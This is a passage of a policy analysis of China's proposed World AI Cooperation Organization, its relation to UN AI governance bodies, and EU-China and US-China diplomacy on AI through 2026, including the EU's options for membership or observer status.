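Kimi K3 should remain available because Moonshot has already released it, but the release of its successors is less certain. Even under simplified licensing, officials could refuse or delay a release, so the supply of new open models would depend partly on how the Chinese government views the risks. Such caution is reasonable in itself, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

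The draft's treatment of deployment abroad fits less well with China's diplomacy. Kenya could go on using a restricted Chinese model through an app, but the supplier would need Beijing's permission to install it in a Kenyan data centre. The draft controls the kind of access that would give a customer more independence and leaves alone the kind that keeps it dependent on the supplier, which is the opposite of what a government that took the language about sovereignty seriously would want.

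Xi's offer may still have value, since the training places and weather warnings do not obviously need a country's most sensitive technology, and the draft may change before it becomes final. But the draft weakens China's complaint about other countries' "technological monopolies", because Beijing would also be deciding, on security grounds, which AI its partners may have. WAICO's aim of a non-discriminatory environment for AI would apply to Chinese licensing officials as well as American ones.

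### Next to the UN or in competition with it

The 2023 Initiative supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, but WAICO is outside the UN system. It doesn't need the General Assembly's approval for its budget or plans, and governments that have not joined have no vote.

Guterres nevertheless told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua. This is a fair description of where the ideas came from, since both emphasise sovereignty and developing countries. It is less accurate about the institution, because the Initiative favoured working through the UN. Guterres may simply have wanted to stay on good terms with China. His remark does not commit any UN body to anything, and the rest of his speech gave little support to leaving AI to WAICO. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies",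 and announced that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. More than 20 countries, including China, had already joined a UN network for capacity-building.

The UN also has the two bodies that China's 2025 Action Plan supported. Pan (2025), in *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Establishing New Mechanisms for Global AI Governance*, reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who are to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They present annual reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the evidence. Dialogue sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body is responsible for finding a country a supplier or training its engineers.

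The UN bodies could sensibly study and debate AI while WAICO runs projects, but standards and rules would be harder to divide. If WAICO's members agree on how to test a model before the UN Dialogue has discussed it, they will arrive in New York with a common position that the United States, India and the EU had no part in writing. China would see nothing wrong with this, since the G7 published its own code for AI developers in 2023 without consulting China or any developing country.

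Beijing argues for a separate body mainly on grounds of representation. Economic Daily's *Global Governance of AI Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries have far too little say in it. Developing countries make the last complaint themselves. When the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called it essential that developing countries take a full part in shaping AI governance. They make up nearly all of WAICO's membership but only a minority of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the OECD-linked body with which SESEC compares WAICO.

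### How much support the signatures show

In May 2026, Basu argued that developing countries had not backed the architecture China was proposing. That claim became out of date at the July ceremony, where Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa all signed. These five countries are electoral democracies with other partners to choose from, so support for China's proposal extended beyond its closest friends.

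Part of Basu's argument still holds. The 38 members are far fewer than the 143 countries that sponsored China's UN resolution in 2024, or the more than 80 that attended the first meeting of the Group of Friends. Diplomatic support often shrinks as the commitment grows, but the drop does suggest that many governments like Chinese help with AI more than they like a Chinese-led institution. Members can also join other bodies, and Brazil and Senegal belong to GPAI. The governments that gave their reasons in Shanghai mostly talked about models, computing power and regional offices. A government can want all of these without sharing Beijing's view that the state should decide what a chatbot may discuss.

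The analyst Veronika Blablová sees WAICO largely as a container for China's existing bilateral projects, through which norms may spread along with infrastructure. Tokayev's speech supports her first point, since a digital bridge under the Belt and Road is a bilateral project that needs no new organisation. SESEC also sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

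Norms could spread this way without anyone pressuring a member. A country might accept a Chinese system for its public services and send the officials who will run it on a Chinese course. They would learn how Chinese regulators classify risks and test models, and that would be the approach they knew when they wrote their own rules. The next system would have to work with the first, so the tender would favour products built to the same specifications. If WAICO then harmonised those specifications, they would become the official standard. American and European suppliers benefit from the same process, and the White House's plan to export complete packages of chips, models and standards relies on it.

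This is still a prediction, as WAICO has not yet published a standard to compare with China's. When it does, members will be able to object in the Council. But SESEC notes that most of them have limited technical capabilities, and a ministry with a handful of engineers would find it hard to assess a draft standard without asking its Chinese supplier for advice.

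## Beijing's approach to Europe from 2023 to 2026

The European Union officially describes China as a partner, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance", terms it set out in a March 2019 strategy paper. All three apply to AI, because the two sides share some safety worries, their companies compete, and they disagree about what a state may do to its own citizens with the technology. Since 2023 European officials have kept talking to Beijing about AI but have agreed to very little.

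### From the digital dialogue to the Paris summit

On 18 September 2023, a month before Xi announced the Initiative, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová met Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing in Beijing for the EU-China High-level Digital Dialogue. They exchanged views on AI but reached no common position. The most concrete result was an action plan on the safety of products sold online.

France went further when Xi visited Paris in May 2024, issuing a joint statement with China on AI and global governance that supported safe AI and a strong role for the UN. France also invited China to take part in the AI summit it was planning, and China invited France to take part in that July's World AI Conference. The statement did not bind the EU, but it gave Beijing a text on AI agreed with a G7 member.

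Zhang attended the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, France, India and the EU, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian regimes, while Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Unusually, China and the EU had agreed on a position that Washington rejected. Signing was easy for Beijing because the statement was not binding and required no change in Chinese policy.

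### Two accounts of the July 2025 summit

European Council President António Costa and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met Xi in Beijing on 24 July 2025, two days before Li Qiang proposed the new world organisation. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025), Xi offered "policy communication and practical cooperation" on AI. The offer comes at the end of his proposals, after climate change, and the ministry records no European reply to it.

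The EU's account of the summit, the European Council's *25th EU-China summit* (2025), does not mention AI. On digital matters, it contains only complaints about European companies' limited access to China, unclear Chinese rules on data, and cyberattacks from China. It lists areas where cooperation had advanced since 2023, including areas as narrow as drug precursors and the protection of regional food names. *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* does not mention AI either.

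The two accounts are compatible, since each side publishes what it wants people to notice. Xi probably made the offer, and the Europeans probably thought it too vague to mention next to a €305 billion trade deficit and the war in Ukraine. The summit's only joint statement was on climate, where officials could build on years of shared work on emissions trading, while they had nothing comparable on AI.

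### Contacts at a lower level

President Emmanuel Macron called Xi in June 2026, before the G7 summit, where China had no seat (Quartz, 2026). Most of that year's contacts on AI were less prominent.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, spoke at the World AI Conference again in July. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies behind the committee, presented his appearance as strengthening engagement with China. The committee's work helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI law, so the committee is one of the few places where talks with Chinese experts could have a practical effect. In November the state-run China Economic Net reported in *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026) that European "stakeholders" wanted deeper engagement on security standards. The remark came from the chair of a study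 group at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, who does not speak for any European government.

The broadest discussion took place in Hangzhou in September, at the 21st round table between the China Economic and Social Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. The European committee represents employers, workers and civil society, and can advise the EU but not commit it. The only detailed account is *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China.org.cn. Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese employers' representative, argued that no country could manage AI's risks alone or keep them out, because data crosses borders. Luka Bogdan, from the civil society group, warned that losing control of AI would have unforeseeable consequences. Miao Wei, from China's main political advisory body, wanted police forces to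 cooperate against AI-related crime.

The round table's more practical suggestions were far from EU policy. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, listed chip production among the areas where the two sides could help each other. Three months earlier, the EU had joined an American initiative meant to keep China out of the chip supply chain.

### The reported invitation to join WAICO

In October 2026 the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had invited the European Commission to join WAICO. Zerkalo's *China Has Proposed That the EU Join an AI Alliance* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary, in Russian, of that report, adds that the Commission told national experts about the proposal that week. Neither Brussels nor Beijing appears to have publicly confirmed the invitation.

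The report is plausible. If the Commission did brief experts from the member states, dozens of people would have known and any of them could have told a journalist. An invitation would also fit China's public statements. Foreign minister Wang Yi had welcomed "all parties" to the organisation in June, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. However, Rapporteur put the membership at 28 countries when it had reached 38 by August, so its sources may not have followed WAICO closely. It is also unclear from Rapporteur's report whether China was offering full membership or something less.

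Under the rules that SESEC describes, states can join WAICO but intergovernmental organisations can only observe, so the EU could not become a member.

| Route | WAICO's rules | Decision in Europe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU as a member | Membership is for states, so WAICO would probably have to amend its agreement | Approval by member states in the EU Council, and probably by the European Parliament | A seat on WAICO's Council |
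| EU as an observer | Possible if WAICO's Council agrees | A mandate from the member states | Access to meetings, probably without a vote |
| A member state as a member | Open | National signature and ratification, within the limits of EU law | A seat on WAICO's Council |
| A member state as an observer | Possible if WAICO's Council agrees | The national government | Access to meetings, probably without a vote |

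Full EU membership would be possible if WAICO's members amended its treaty, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization amended its constitution in 1991 to admit the European Community, the EU's predecessor. But they would need a good reason to change a new treaty for the EU before it had agreed to join. Observer status is the realistic option. It would let the Commission follow WAICO's work on standards and let Beijing publicize the EU's presence in Shanghai.

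In either case, the Commission could hardly accept on its own. It sought the member states' authorisation before signing even a non-binding American declaration on supply chains, and a Chinese-led treaty organisation is far more contentious.

An EU member state could join WAICO alone and take part in training or research. It could not accept WAICO rules that conflicted with the EU's AI law, because the EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over international agreements that may affect its common rules. Beijing won over individual European governments in 2015, when Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese-led development bank, despite American objections. But the bank offered a share in financing large projects, and WAICO has less to offer a rich country such as Germany, which does not need China to train its officials.

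### Beijing's case to Europe

Beijing's easiest argument is that both sides believe in regulating AI. State media often quote Europeans making it. China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026) quotes Charles Michel, Costa's predecessor, who called for EU-China frameworks to "reduce risks and manage competition". He was speaking at a forum run by the China Europe International Business School, where he is now a professor. In Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), Jens Eskelund, who has led the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, warns that two parallel sets of AI standards would raise companies' costs. Both men presumably believe what they say, but state publications select which Europeans to quote.

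This argument has some merit. China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, and both Chinese and EU law require labels on some AI-generated content. A shared technical format for those labels would be useful and would not require political agreement. However, the Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that no EU institution could help enforce.

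The EU is also receptive to Xi's appeal to multilateralism. According to the Chinese account of the 2025 summit, Xi described China and the EU as forces for multilateralism, and according to the European account, the leaders agreed to safeguard it. But the two sides mean slightly different things by the term. Chinese diplomats prefer talks between governments, while the EU also wants companies, engineers and campaign groups to take part.

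Beijing's third argument is that Europe should keep its distance from Washington. Xi told the EU leaders that China supported their "strategic autonomy" and that no third party should control the EU-China relationship. State media became blunter after the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. In the Global Times article *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, Tao (2026) quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University warning that Europe might have to buy more American technology and submit to American rules on its own territory.

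Ding has a point about dependence, and many Europeans agree with him. But China has used the same kind of leverage. At the 2025 summit, von der Leyen complained that Chinese export controls on rare earths and magnets had put "significant strain" on some European companies. A European government that wanted to depend less on other countries would also have to depend less on China.

### The European argument over engagement

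The best European case for engagement is narrow. Chinese open-weight models already circulate in Europe, regardless of diplomacy. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously, users everywhere would benefit. She adds that abrupt changes in US policy on foreign access to advanced models could make China look like the more predictable partner.

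This supports talks on test methods, serious incidents and AI-enabled crime. None of these talks requires a European seat in WAICO, since officials could hold them through the UN's AI dialogue, the international standards bodies or the China AI Safety and Development Association. The one advantage of observer status would be seeing WAICO's draft standards before they are final.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, makes the opposing case in the same CEIAS collection. He doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing institutions, and thinks China does not need it to. WAICO could make China's approach look normal by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and its members could then promote that approach in more influential bodies. He believes this competes directly with the EU's effort to write human rights into the rules for AI. He also thinks China's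 talk of sovereignty means deference to state control of information.

He concedes that China's bid for leadership is still "more aspirational than impactful". But he identifies a real drawback of joining that advocates of engagement tend to overlook. The EU's presence would lend WAICO credibility even if European officials objected to everything in the meetings. They would also sit with Russia and Belarus, both under EU sanctions, in an organisation that plans to match countries with AI suppliers.

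Caster calls Serbia's founding membership a "wake-up call" and urges Europe to watch which countries follow. Georgia had already signed when CEIAS published this on 4 August. Both countries are candidates for EU membership, although in 2024 EU leaders declared Georgia's accession process effectively halted. Either would have to adopt the EU's AI law in full to join, even as a WAICO member.

Serbia hosted the 2024 summit of the Global Partnership on AI, and Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI. Both governments seem to be joining several AI governance efforts, so neither signature proves that a country has chosen China's model. Caster's concern is still reasonable, because EU candidates are supposed to be moving closer to EU policy.

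### Where the EU has placed itself

The EU governs AI mainly through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The Act sets duties according to risk, as China's texts recommend, but it is binding and carries fines. It bans some uses, including certain forms of social scoring, and applies to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The EU therefore already has considerable influence over Chinese AI products without belonging to any organisation with China.

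The EU has backed the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. This is the treaty that Georgia signed. The EU signed it in September 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission proposed that the Union conclude it, the step that makes a treaty binding. The treaty's text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), opposes the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship. It also requires governments to offer remedies for human rights violations, including a way for people to complain to an authority, and the 2023 Initiative has no equivalent requirement.

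The treaty is weaker than its preamble suggests. It excludes national defence, and it lets each government exempt activities that protect national security and choose how to address risks from private companies. These provisions would let a government avoid awkward cases, but Beijing would still find it difficult to sign.

The EU has sided with Washington on supply chains. It has joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping formed in late 2025 that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. The European Commission signed on the EU's behalf, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Member states' ambassadors had approved the step without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined individually alongside the EU on 23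 June, and Finland and Sweden were already members (RANE, 2026).

The debate over joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, was more contentious than the vote. France described the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe, and French and other European governments asked whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. Supporters argued that Europe makes too few advanced chips to act alone and would do better to help shape the rules as a member, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

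The declaration is not legally binding, and the EU insisted that it not affect European regulation. Agence Europe reports that, in return for joining, the Commission wanted Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. China cannot make Europe a comparable offer because it is short of such chips itself.

### The United States and China open their own dialogue

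Membership of the two groupings overlaps a little. Kazakhstan was due to join Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Washington apparently wants to stop this, and in August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the United States enforced this, even observer status in WAICO could put Europe's access to chips at risk.

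A month later, after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. As reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their statements match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

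Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement leaves unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. Associated Press reporter Wu (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit as a whole in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

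Even a limited U.S.-Chinese agreement makes it harder for Washington to object if Europeans discuss AI safety with China. It does not make WAICO more attractive, because the United States got its channel without joining any organization. Since the channel is bilateral, European governments would have to rely on Washington or Beijing to tell them about a serious AI incident that began in either country.
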